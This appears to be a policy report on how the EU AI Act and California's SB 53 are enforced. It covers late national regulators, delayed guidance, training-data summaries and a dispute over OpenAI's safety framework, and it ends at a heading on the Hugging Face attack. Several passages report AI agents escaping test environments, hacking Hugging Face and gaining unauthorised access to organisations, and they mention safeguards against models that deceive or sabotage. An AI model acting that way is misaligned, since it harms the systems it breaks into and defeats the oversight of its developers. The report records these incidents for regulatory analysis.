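Marcelin (2026), in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a note from the European Parliament's research service, describes a divided system. The Commission alone supervises general-purpose AI models. National authorities enforce most of the rules on AI systems, such as a program that ranks job applicants. Article 70 told each government to name the national competent authorities that would do this:

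- at least one notifying authority, which approves and monitors the organisations that certify some high-risk systems before sale;
- at least one market surveillance authority, which checks systems already on the market and can demand documents and impose fines;
- a single point of contact, chosen from the market surveillance authorities.

High-risk systems are those used in sensitive areas such as hiring, education and policing, or as safety components of products. The Act imposes its strictest requirements, short of a ban, on these systems.

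The authorities must be independent and have enough staff and money. The European Commission wrote to remind governments that by the same date they had to report on those resources and notify it of their national rules on penalties. Without such rules, a regulator that finds a breach may have no legal basis for a fine. Governments also had more to do after appointing authorities. In *The AI Act*, Zenner (2024) counted 88 responsibilities that the Act places on the national level.

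### Counting the authorities

A government announces an authority when it names one in a speech, a memorandum or a draft law. It designates the authority when a law or decree in force assigns the role, and it notifies the authority when it tells the Commission about it. Many governments took only the first one or two of these steps.

Whether Spain counts as having appointed its AI Act authorities depends on the measure. Spain gave its AI agency the market surveillance role and told the Commission, so *Portugal is not alone* (ECO News, 2025) counted it among the states that had appointed a regulator. But in June 2026 Spain's notifying authority was still only proposed in a draft law, so a tracker kept by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, classed Spain as partly finished.

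Pinto (2025), in *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, used the most generous measure, searching public documents up to 23 July 2025 and including plans that no parliament had adopted. ECO News and Marcelin relied on the Commission's list of notifications. The latest figures come from the Commission, as reported by Politico and by *Ευρώπη* (2026), an article in the Greek financial newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος.

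| Date | Source | What the source counted | States, out of 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 July 2025 | Pinto | Public plans naming authorities | 14 |
| 3 September 2025 | ECO News | Regulators on the Commission's list | 7 |
| March 2026 | Marcelin | Single points of contact on the Commission's list | 8 |
| 17 June 2026 | Future of Life Institute | Both kinds of authority designated | 9 (another 12 partly finished, 6 with none) |
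| 9 November 2026 | Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος | Final decisions, by subtraction | 11 (another 10 provisional, 6 with none) |

Pinto included a Bulgarian plan from a minor party and an unofficial German draft, neither endorsed by its government, so the fall from 14 to seven doesn't mean that governments withdrew their appointments. She also found that 21 states had not submitted an implementing law a week before the deadline.

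Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος reports that 16 states missed the deadline, but 16 is the number that had still not finished in November, 15 months later. The total that missed it is higher because other states finished late. Italy's law took effect in October 2025, Slovenia's in November 2025 and Finland's in January 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute.

The six states with no authority in November were Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Hungary and Slovakia. This is consistent with the June tracker for every state except Hungary. In June, Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria and Croatia had named nobody, and Slovakia had only a draft law. The tracker classed Hungary as finished because a government decree had appointed a minister and the national accreditation body. Hungary may never have notified the Commission, or may have changed its arrangements after June.

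The rows in the table aren't strictly comparable, but no count of finished appointments reaches half of the member states. The counts also measure only formal compliance, so a government that named an agency but gave it no staff would still count as finished.

### Denmark and Germany

Denmark's implementing law took effect on 2 August 2025, the day of the deadline. It made the Danish Agency for Digital Government the notifying authority, the coordinating market surveillance authority and the single point of contact. It also gave market surveillance roles to the data protection authority and the court administration.

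Germany had also picked its main regulator early. Zenner wrote in August 2024 that it had chosen the Federal Network Agency, which already regulated telecommunications, to handle market surveillance. But the draft law Pinto found predated the 2025 federal election. The digital ministry's next draft was dated 11 September 2025, almost six weeks after the deadline, according to the law blog Technology's Legal Edge. The government consulted the federal states and industry associations, and the cabinet adopted a bill in February 2026. In June, it still had to pass both chambers of parliament.

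Germany's choice was already known, and the delay was mainly in turning it into law. The election interrupted drafting, and the consultation and parliamentary stages came afterwards. Germany also wanted sector regulators to keep responsibility for their own fields, which takes more negotiation than giving most of the work to one agency.

A country with a complicated regulatory structure can still set it up quickly. In 2025, Ireland assigned market surveillance to 15 existing bodies through a statutory instrument, a form of secondary legislation that doesn't have to go through parliament as a full bill. The choice of legal instrument and the political calendar probably affect speed more than the number of regulators does, though a handful of countries is too small a sample to confirm this.

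Compliance with another duty in the AI Act supports this explanation. Governments also had to list the public bodies that protect fundamental rights, and by June 2026 all 27 had done so. Austria had listed 19 bodies but had no competent authority under Article 70. Listing bodies that already supervise other laws is much easier than passing a law to give an agency new powers.

Denmark's success was also incomplete. B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported in August that Denmark had not assigned national oversight of the rules that had just begun to apply, and that people had no way to file complaints under them in Denmark. The 2025 law apparently did not cover the newer duties. A state can therefore count as on time by every measure above and still be unable to enforce part of the Act.

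### What the missing authorities affect

In an open letter published by the Austrian digital rights group epicenter.works, 31 organisations argued that the Act's existing bans "cannot be enforced" without national authorities and penalty rules. Without these, they said, people would have nowhere to complain, and the system for certifying high-risk products could not operate.

Only a notifying authority can approve the organisations that issue certificates. A manufacturer that is ready for a required outside assessment could therefore find no approved organisation in its country if the government has not appointed an authority. It might find one in another member state, if that state has appointed its authority and the authority has approved an organisation.

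An EU-wide ban on AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent began to apply on 2 December 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that national authorities and the Commission's AI Office will enforce it, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. People can also go directly to court, but a lawsuit takes time and money, while a complaint to a regulator is normally free. People therefore still have less protection where an authority is missing.

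Some national authorities have started work. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that member states met in Brussels on 18 November and compared their experience of market surveillance and prohibited practices.

### The Commission and the standards bodies miss their deadlines

Companies need to know whether a system is high-risk before they can prepare it for the rules. The Act therefore required the Commission to publish guidelines, with practical examples, "no later than 2 February 2026" (quoted in Hyperight's *European Commission Misses Legal Deadline for AI Act Classification Guidelines*). The high-risk duties were due to begin six months later.

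The Commission missed that date. It then planned to release a draft by the end of February, explaining that it was working through months of feedback (Andrews, *European Commission misses deadline for AI Act guidance on high-risk systems*). It missed the new date as well (CADE, *EU Commission to delay high risk AI guidance*). It released the guidelines on 19 May, more than three months after the original deadline, and still only as a draft for consultation (Duball, *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*).

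The technical standards were even later. The AI Act states its requirements in general terms, such as managing risk or keeping adequate records, and standards turn them into engineering steps. A company that follows a standard the EU has formally recognised is presumed to meet the matching requirement. The Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards. Andrews reports that the two bodies missed a deadline in autumn 2025 and were aiming for the end of 2026. In August 2026 the law firm King & Spalding described the standards as unfinished.

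Responsibility for these delays is disputed. The organisations behind the open letter blame industry for most of the delay to the standards, and wanted the Commission to find other measures instead of waiting. The two missed deadlines differ legally, because the Act set the date for the Commission's guidelines, while the standards were due under a request from the Commission.

### How the delays led to the Omnibus

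In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules as part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The standards were already late, but the guidelines weren't due for more than two months. The missed deadline for the guidelines therefore can't have prompted the proposal, though it later made the proposal harder to oppose.

Renate Nikolay, a senior Commission official, told a parliamentary committee on 26 January 2026 that the standards weren't ready, and that the Commission had therefore used the Omnibus to allow more time for standards, specifications or guidelines. Andrews notes that Commission representatives had promised the previous summer to keep to the timetable.

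Early on, the Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, agreed on the broad direction of the amendments, including fixed new dates. But talks on 28 April ended without a deal, and IAPP's *Notes from the AI Governance Center* describes companies wondering whether to start assuming the August deadline would hold. Negotiators reached an agreement in principle on 7 May. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk duties would otherwise have begun to apply.

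| High-risk systems | Original date | New date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems used in sensitive areas, such as hiring, policing and education | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| Systems in products that other EU safety laws already cover | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

The Omnibus left in place EU governments' duty to designate national authorities, which Mondaq's *AI Act Implementation* still lists as in force since August 2025. Several transparency duties, such as telling people that they are talking to a chatbot, also began on 2 August 2026.

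### Whether postponement was prudent

Without the postponement, companies would have had to obey rules whose scope the Commission had explained only in draft and whose technical standards didn't exist. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) thought this made the August 2026 deadline unrealistic for many businesses. Companies have to audit their AI systems, set up risk management and write technical documentation, and some then need an outside assessment. Careful companies might have done all of this and then had to redo it when the standards came out, which careless companies would have avoided by waiting.

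Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, argued that policymakers should give companies the same leeway they had given themselves. The argument is fair on equal treatment but weaker on safety, because a delay does nothing for people harmed by a faulty hiring or policing system, even if it treats companies and officials equally.

Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act for the Parliament, objected that the proposal created uncertainty of its own because companies couldn't know whether it would pass. She also thought it gave the impression that the Commission had focused on the Omnibus instead of meeting its existing duties. The open letter describes a similar effect on governments, which hesitated to pass implementing laws that the EU might soon amend and thereby strengthened the case for postponement.

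The Commission and most EU governments had a large part in a decision that benefited them. The Commission proposed more time for work it had not finished, and the Council approved the change when most of the governments represented in it had not finished appointing their regulators. Some members of the European Parliament suspected that months of pressure from the US government and large technology companies had also influenced the proposal.

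Postponing the deadline could also weaken the rules permanently. Under the original Act, high-risk systems already on the market before August 2026 had to comply only if their design later changed significantly, except that those provided or used by public authorities had to comply by 2030. If this cut-off moves along with the main deadline, companies will have 16 more months to release systems that may never have to meet the requirements.

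On balance, the postponement was reasonable for companies by the spring of 2026, because the guidance and standards they had been told to expect did not exist. The same excuse is hard to extend to governments, since a ministry can name a regulator without a technical standard, as Denmark and Ireland did.

The usefulness of the delay will depend on what the Commission and the standards bodies do with the extra time. In November 2026, the Commission published a draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessments that some users of high-risk systems must complete from December 2027. That leaves about a year to finish and test the form. Companies will have a similar period to apply the standards if they arrive at the end of 2026 as planned, and less if they are delayed again.

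### The infringement procedure

The Commission can take a government to court for breaking EU law. The procedure has several stages, and a government can end it at any of them by complying.

1. The Commission sends a letter of formal notice, and the government normally has two months to reply.
2. If the reply is unsatisfactory, the Commission can issue a reasoned opinion, which sets out the breach and gives a final period to correct it.
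3. If the breach continues, the Commission can refer the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which can rule that the state has broken the law.
4. If the state disobeys the ruling, the Commission can return to the Court and ask for a lump sum, a periodic penalty or both.

Governments must write EU directives into national law. If a government fails to notify the Commission that it has done so, the Commission can request financial sanctions the first time it goes to court. The Brussels Times' *EU challenges 16 Member States over stalled energy charter withdrawals* reports that France faced this risk over a renewable energy directive. The AI Act is a regulation, so this rule doesn't apply. A government that never appointed an AI regulator would have to lose in court and then ignore the judgment before it paid anything.

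The Commission does not appear to have opened a case over Article 70. According to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament, wrote to the Commission in November 2026 asking it to start formal proceedings against the late governments, which suggests that it had not yet done so.

Ten days after that report, the Commission acted against governments that had failed to designate authorities under a different law, the EU's regulation on deforestation. EUbusiness' *November 2026 EU infringements package* (2026) lists formal notices to Bulgaria, Greece, Malta and Poland. The deadline for designating those authorities was 30 December 2023, so the Commission took almost three years to send the notices. At that pace, it would send the first notices over Article 70 in about June 2028, six months after the postponed rules on hiring and policing systems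 begin to apply.

The Commission has moved faster outside the AI Act. It has already sent reasoned opinions to Bulgaria and Austria for failing to appoint an authority under the methane regulation, a step due in February 2025. Both countries were also among the six with no AI authority in November 2026, and Bulgaria is part of the deforestation case too. Some of the delay may therefore come from how slowly certain governments set up regulators of any kind, and have little to do with AI.

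The number of late governments can't explain the Commission's restraint either. In September 2026, it sent formal notices to all 27 member states over one directive on industrial pollution, according to The Brussels Times' *EU targets majority of member states for missed deadlines on key reforms*. Sending a notice takes little effort and doesn't commit the Commission to further action. The Commission may have preferred to settle the Omnibus first, or may have found it awkward to pursue governments while its own guidelines were late. Since the Omnibus took effect in July, only the second reason could still apply.

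The Commission can bring infringement cases against member states but not against itself. If it misses a deadline, a member state or the European Parliament can ask the Court of Justice to rule that it has unlawfully failed to act. The Commission would have to comply with such a ruling, but the Court cannot fine it for the delay.

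## General-purpose AI model providers under the AI Act

The missing national authorities matter much less for providers of general-purpose AI models, because the Commission supervises those providers itself through its AI Office. Their duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, so for a year a provider could ignore them without risking a fine. Comparing what providers published before and after August 2026 gives some idea of how much the threat of enforcement affected them.

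### What providers must do

The Commission's guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and it can generate language, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. Under Article 53, anyone who puts such a model on the EU market must:

- write technical documentation and give it to the AI Office on request;
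- tell companies that build products on the model what it can and can't do;
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content used to train the model.

Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", the most capable models, which could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a hundred times the ordinary threshold. The provider must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce the risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and cyberattack. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists the risks the Commission has in mind, which include chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over the model.

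Providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to publish the training summary, as WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data* explains. If a company released one model in June 2025 and its successor that September, it had to publish a summary for the successor immediately but can wait until August 2027 for the older model. A researcher who finds no summary therefore has to know when the model came onto the market before calling the omission a breach.

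### The Code of Practice

In July 2025, the Commission published a Code of Practice that independent experts had drafted to help providers comply. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The last is only for providers of models with systemic risk. Signing is voluntary, but the duties in Articles 53 and 55 apply whether or not a provider signs.

A signatory can show that it complies with those duties by following the Code. A company that doesn't sign must show that it complies by other adequate means, which the Commission assesses. Under Article 101, the Commission must also take commitments under the Code into account when it sets fines. A signatory that breaks one of those commitments has not necessarily broken the law, but it can no longer use the Code as proof that it complies.

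The Commission's list of signatories to the Code includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Elon Musk's xAI announced in July 2025 that it would sign only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused that month to sign any part of the Code, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act.

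The Code doesn't cover the duty to publish a training summary, for which providers must use a separate template from the AI Office. Maynard, who compiled a dataset of the summaries, found shortly before enforcement began that Anthropic and Mistral had signed the Code but had not published a summary using the template. Meta had used it to publish one for its Muse Spark model.

### How many providers published training summaries

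The template is a six-page form. Providers must identify the model, describe each type of data they used (public, private, scraped, user-generated and synthetic) and explain how they respected copyright opt-outs and removed illegal content. Researchers can search for the completed forms without a company's help, so compliance is better measured for this duty than for any other in the Act's rules for models.

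*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) gives an early count of public summaries. Two of the three researchers work at the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, which repeated the count in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). Between the two counts, ADAPT Centre's *New Findings from a Mozilla-funded project at the AI Accountability Lab* (2026) gave the number of providers.

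| Date in 2026 | Source | Summaries found |
|---|---|---|
| 12 January | Blankvoort and colleagues | 5 summaries |
| 24 March | ADAPT Centre | 4 providers, all with small or open-source models |
| About July | Maynard | 11 models from 7 providers, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI |
| 7 August | AI Accountability Lab | 39 summaries |

The large companies mostly published close to the date when the Commission could begin to fine them. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* had earlier suggested that they were delaying until enforcement began, and the later counts fit that explanation well. The threat of fines may not explain the whole increase, because companies also released new models during those months and the researchers may have become better at finding the forms.

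The lab thinks that about 20 models still lacked a summary in August, not counting those with the 2027 deadline. If each summary covered one model, the compliance rate would be 39 out of 59, or 66%. But Google publishes single documents for whole families of models, so the 39 summaries could cover many more models, and the true rate could be higher. The lab also counted some models that may not need their own summary. For example, OpenAI had published one for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol. The lab acknowledges that OpenAI may not owe a second summary if Luna is Sol's base model and the two don't differ significantly.

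The lab found a summary from only one Chinese provider, MiniMax. It found none from DeepSeek, Alibaba or several others that had recently released models.

### The quality of the summaries

Blankvoort and colleagues also designed 242 checks to grade the forms on transparency and usefulness. They grade transparency on whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct, and usefulness on whether people can find the information and understand it well enough to act on it, for example by asserting copyright.

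The lab had graded 38 of the 39 summaries by 7 August. Average scores were mostly C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. Most providers named Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, but didn't say which version they had used, so publishers can't check whether their pages were included. No provider listed the specific websites it had crawled, although the template requires this. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" a method to filter illegal content, so readers can't tell whether it did. The researchers found several companies' summaries only after a long search or by accident.

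The lab concluded that most providers were treating the summaries as a formality to avoid real compliance. Every provider left out the website lists that the template explicitly requires, which supports this conclusion. The letter grades are weaker evidence because they depend on one research group's reading of the Act and the Commission's explanatory notice. The AI Office might still accept a summary that the group graded D for usefulness.

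Even a complete summary would be of limited help to copyright holders. The AI Office can check that a provider filled in the template correctly, but it won't check whether the provider used a particular work, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance*. Copyright holders have to prove in court that their work was used. A detailed summary could give them evidence, so providers have a reason to be vague, much as New York employers have a reason not to post a poor bias audit. The lab noticed that no summary mentioned any of the data sources at issue in current lawsuits over AI training.

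Outsiders can measure much less under Article 55, because providers generally send their risk assessments and incident reports to the AI Office in confidence. In an open letter that Uuk summarised in November, several AI safety groups and two members of the European Parliament objected that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to develop the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results.

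### From an information request to a fine

The AI Office can talk to a provider informally before it uses any formal power. If it sends a request for information under Article 91, it must state the legal basis, the purpose, the information required and the deadline. When the answers aren't enough to judge compliance, Article 92 lets the Office evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and the provider must give them access to the model.

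If the AI Office finds a problem, the Commission can require the provider to correct it or reduce the risk. In serious cases, the Commission can restrict the model's availability in the EU, withdraw the model or recall it. Cornelißen (2026) reported in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier mentioned these powers in September when a journalist asked about OpenAI's agents.

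The Commission can fine a provider for an intentional or negligent breach, and it doesn't have to restrict the model first. The maximum fine under Article 101 is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. An implementing regulation, in force since 10 August 2026, sets out how the Commission opens proceedings and how the provider can see the file and respond to preliminary findings (Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*).

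Companies that build products on a model can complain to the Commission if they think its provider has broken the rules. A complaint could give the AI Office grounds to send a request, though it doesn't prove a violation by itself.

### The requests since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, but Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* had already reported the requests on 26 August.

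The Commission asked some developers of the most advanced models how they protect models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said it had not sent these questions to every provider because it was already in close contact with some. More than 30 companies received separate questions about copyright because, Virkkunen said, they had not published a training summary or had not answered informal questions about copyright. This suggests widespread problems but does not prove 30 breaches, because a company may have released only older models or may have met its copyright duties without answering the informal questions.

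The AI Office titled the requests "Simple request for information", which leaves it unclear how binding they were. Mondaq treats requests to model providers as legally binding and warns that ignoring one can lead to a fine of up to the Article 101 maximum. Euractiv also describes a legal duty to answer, but reports that the Commission would send a second request before a company that did not answer risked a fine. Nobody has tested how binding the requests are, and in November Virkkunen told Diário de Notícias (*Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*) that all the companies had answered the questions about security.

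The Commission has also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents the companies disclosed in the summer. OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during tests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Euronews report that both companies first handed over documents voluntarily, and that the AI Office found the documents insufficient.

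On 6 November, the AI Office asked both companies further questions about how many incidents there had been, which had affected Europe, which models were involved and what the companies had changed since. Virkkunen said that both had reported incidents but that the Commission had learned of some from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). A provider that knew about a serious incident and kept it from the AI Office would breach Article 55. But Virkkunen was also talking about other companies, and she added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing.

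The Commission received the replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who expected formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. The Commission had not announced a breach finding or a fine by then.

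### Whether the Act covers models in testing

The hardest legal question in a case against OpenAI or Anthropic may be whether the Act applied at all. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and lawyers whom Constantin cites think this exemption covers the incidents. But Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as its use. Bloomberg's sources suggest the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment.

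The Commission would have an easier case if the model was already on sale when the company tested it, because the exemption covers only work done before a model goes on sale. For an unreleased model, the Commission would have to persuade a court that the mention of development in Article 55 limits the exemption. If it lost, the Act would leave a serious gap, since a model can evidently do damage before anyone sells it.

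### What the absence of fines can show

Four months without a fine is weak evidence that providers are complying. The Commission has to gather information, open proceedings and let the company respond before it can impose a fine, and it received the latest replies from OpenAI and Anthropic only in late November. It also has few people for the work. Before the enforcement powers began, Agence Europe reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety.

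It is also too early to conclude that the Commission is unwilling to fine American companies. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target them, which could make officials cautious. But even without that caution, an investigation would probably not have produced a fine by December.

The missing training summaries are better evidence about compliance, because researchers can identify them without waiting for the Commission. It would also be simpler to bring a case over them than over the escaped agents, since no research exemption protects a model on sale. If the summaries for recent models are still missing in August 2027, when those for older models are due, and the Commission has fined nobody, the newness of its powers will no longer be a good explanation for its inaction.

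## California's frontier AI law and the state's lawsuit against OpenAI

California could enforce its frontier AI law, SB 53, from 1 January 2026, seven months before the European Commission could fine a model provider. Two disputes involving OpenAI have tested the law. In February, a watchdog group accused the company of releasing a model without safeguards that its own safety plan required. In July, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, and the attack reportedly fell outside the law's reporting rules. In November, California sued OpenAI over the attack under two older laws.

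### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a "frontier model", a general model whose training takes more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. That is ten times the threshold at which the EU presumes systemic risk. In AGORA's text of the act, the total includes later fine-tuning as well as the original training run. A model that took 8 × 10^25 operations to train would become a frontier model if its developer spent another 3 × 10^25 on fine-tuning it. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

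Most of the duties concern "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

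| Duty | Who owes it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a frontier AI framework | Large frontier developers | At all times, with a review at least once a year |
| Publish a transparency report | All frontier developers; large ones add summaries of their risk assessments | Before or at the release of a new or substantially modified model |
| Send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets |
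| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | Within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Make no materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | All frontier developers; for large ones, the ban also covers statements about following their frameworks | At all times |

The 15-day reports go to California's Office of Emergency Services. The 24-hour ones go to whichever authority suits the emergency, such as the police.

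A transparency report can be part of a system card, the document that many developers already publish with a new model. The report must give basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. The act doesn't require developers to state in the report how much computing power they used, so an outsider can't use it to check whether a model crosses the 10^26 threshold.

The act sets a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on how serious the violation was. The penalty covers missing or inadequate documents, misleading statements, unreported incidents and failures to follow the framework, but it applies only to large frontier developers. A smaller company that trained a frontier model would have to report a critical safety incident but would face no civil penalty under the act for failing to do so. Few companies are likely to be in that position, because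 training a model of this size is expensive.

### A standard that developers write and can change

SB 53 lists ten subjects that a framework must address, including danger thresholds, the use of outside assessors and the risk that a model circumvents oversight inside the company. It sets no minimum standard for any of them. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis prepared for legislators, explains that developers need only describe "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks.

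Suppose one developer promises to delay releasing any model that crosses a danger threshold, and another promises only that its managers will discuss the result. Each finds that its new model has crossed the threshold and releases it the next day. If the second developer's managers held the discussion, only the first developer has broken the law.

A developer can also change its framework, but it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. On a plain reading, a company could weaken a rule, release a model under the new rule the next day and publish the change three weeks later. The act gives no official the power to reject the justification.

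The legislature had considered a stricter version. According to the committee, lawmakers answered opponents' concerns by dropping independent audits that would have started in 2030 and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million and exempted misleading statements made reasonably and in good faith.

Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* concludes that the act provides only "disclosure of intentions". This is a little harsh, since the act also requires large developers to do what they say they will. But without an audit, the state would often need a whistleblower, an incident or an investigation to learn that a developer hadn't done so.

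The policy analyst Dean Ball has defended the flexible approach, arguing that the technology changes too quickly for legislators to define the best standards. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, agrees that legislators shouldn't write technical standards, but objects to letting the regulated companies write them. Gallagher would prefer a system closer to financial accounting, in which a specialist body writes the rules and a federal regulator oversees that body.

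### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in early February 2026. The company assesses its models under its Preparedness Framework, which sets levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards for each. A model is "High" in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets.

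OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) said that this was the first launch the company was treating as High in cybersecurity, "activating the associated safeguards". OpenAI applied the label as a precaution. It lacked definitive evidence that the model belonged at that level, but the model had passed the thresholds on all three cyber evaluations and the company could not rule the capability out.

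The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had left out one set of those safeguards. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes them as protections against a misaligned model, one that might deceive people, sabotage safety research or hide its true abilities. According to Nolan's summary, the Preparedness Framework requires these protections for models with high cybersecurity risk. If that is correct, OpenAI triggered the requirement when it decided to treat the model as High.

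OpenAI replied that the extra safeguards are needed only when high cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to operate independently over extended periods, as it had said in the safety report released with the model. The company called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had used the report to clarify what it meant. A spokesperson said that the model had not demonstrated long-range autonomy in "proxy evaluations", and that internal experts, including OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this.

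A proxy evaluation measures something related to the ability in question. OpenAI used proxies because it has no definitive test for long-range autonomy.

The critics disputed both steps of this defence. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, thought the wording was unambiguous. Gallagher reports that the AI writers Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler reached the same conclusion. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI couldn't show that the model lacked autonomy, since a less advanced predecessor had led global benchmarks for completing tasks independently. It added that OpenAI should have clarified its own rules before the release if it found them unclear.

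OpenAI's argument about autonomy looks like the weaker part of its defence. It assumed that the model had High cybersecurity capability because it could not rule that out, but it treated the lack of demonstrated autonomy as enough to avoid the safeguards, even though it admits that it has no definitive test for autonomy. OpenAI also advertises in its system card that the model can take on "long-running tasks" involving research and complex execution. These tasks may not meet OpenAI's definition of long-range autonomy, but they make its confidence harder to accept.

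Such judgements merit close examination because companies face commercial pressure when making them. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original safety policy, wrote that it had created "enormous" pressure to declare that models lacked the relevant capabilities, because crossing a threshold would have forced a costly slowdown. He doesn't believe Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result. OpenAI would have faced similar pressure, though that isn't evidence that the pressure affected its judgement.

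The ambiguity would matter in court, but it might not fully protect OpenAI. SB 53's ban on misleading statements has an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith, but there is no similar exception for failing to follow the framework. If a judge preferred the critics' reading, OpenAI could therefore have broken the law even if it sincerely believed it was complying. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, but SB 53 has no rule on whether they should do the same with a safety framework.

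No official finding has settled the dispute. The attorney general's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. When the office summarised its work on AI in October, it listed no case about GPT-5.3-Codex. That doesn't clear OpenAI, since a confidential inquiry could still be running or could have ended without an announcement.

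### Separate frameworks for legal compliance

SB 53 doesn't require a company with more than one safety document to submit the strictest one. Shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it and kept its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. Gallagher describes the compliance framework as significantly thinner, with levels of risk but no binding measures attached to them. An auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed the framework, because it is so easy to follow.

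OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026, three months after the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. If OpenAI commits to less in that document than in its Preparedness Framework, Gallagher's criticism of Anthropic also applies to OpenAI, because the company could ignore a safeguard in the Preparedness Framework and still comply with the framework it designated under SB 53.

The stricter document would still have some legal effect. SB 53 bans false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever the developer makes them. A company could break that ban by advertising a safeguard in a voluntary policy when it knew the safeguard wasn't in use. But the state would have to prove that the statement was materially misleading, which is harder than showing that the company broke a promise in a binding framework.

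### The attack on Hugging Face

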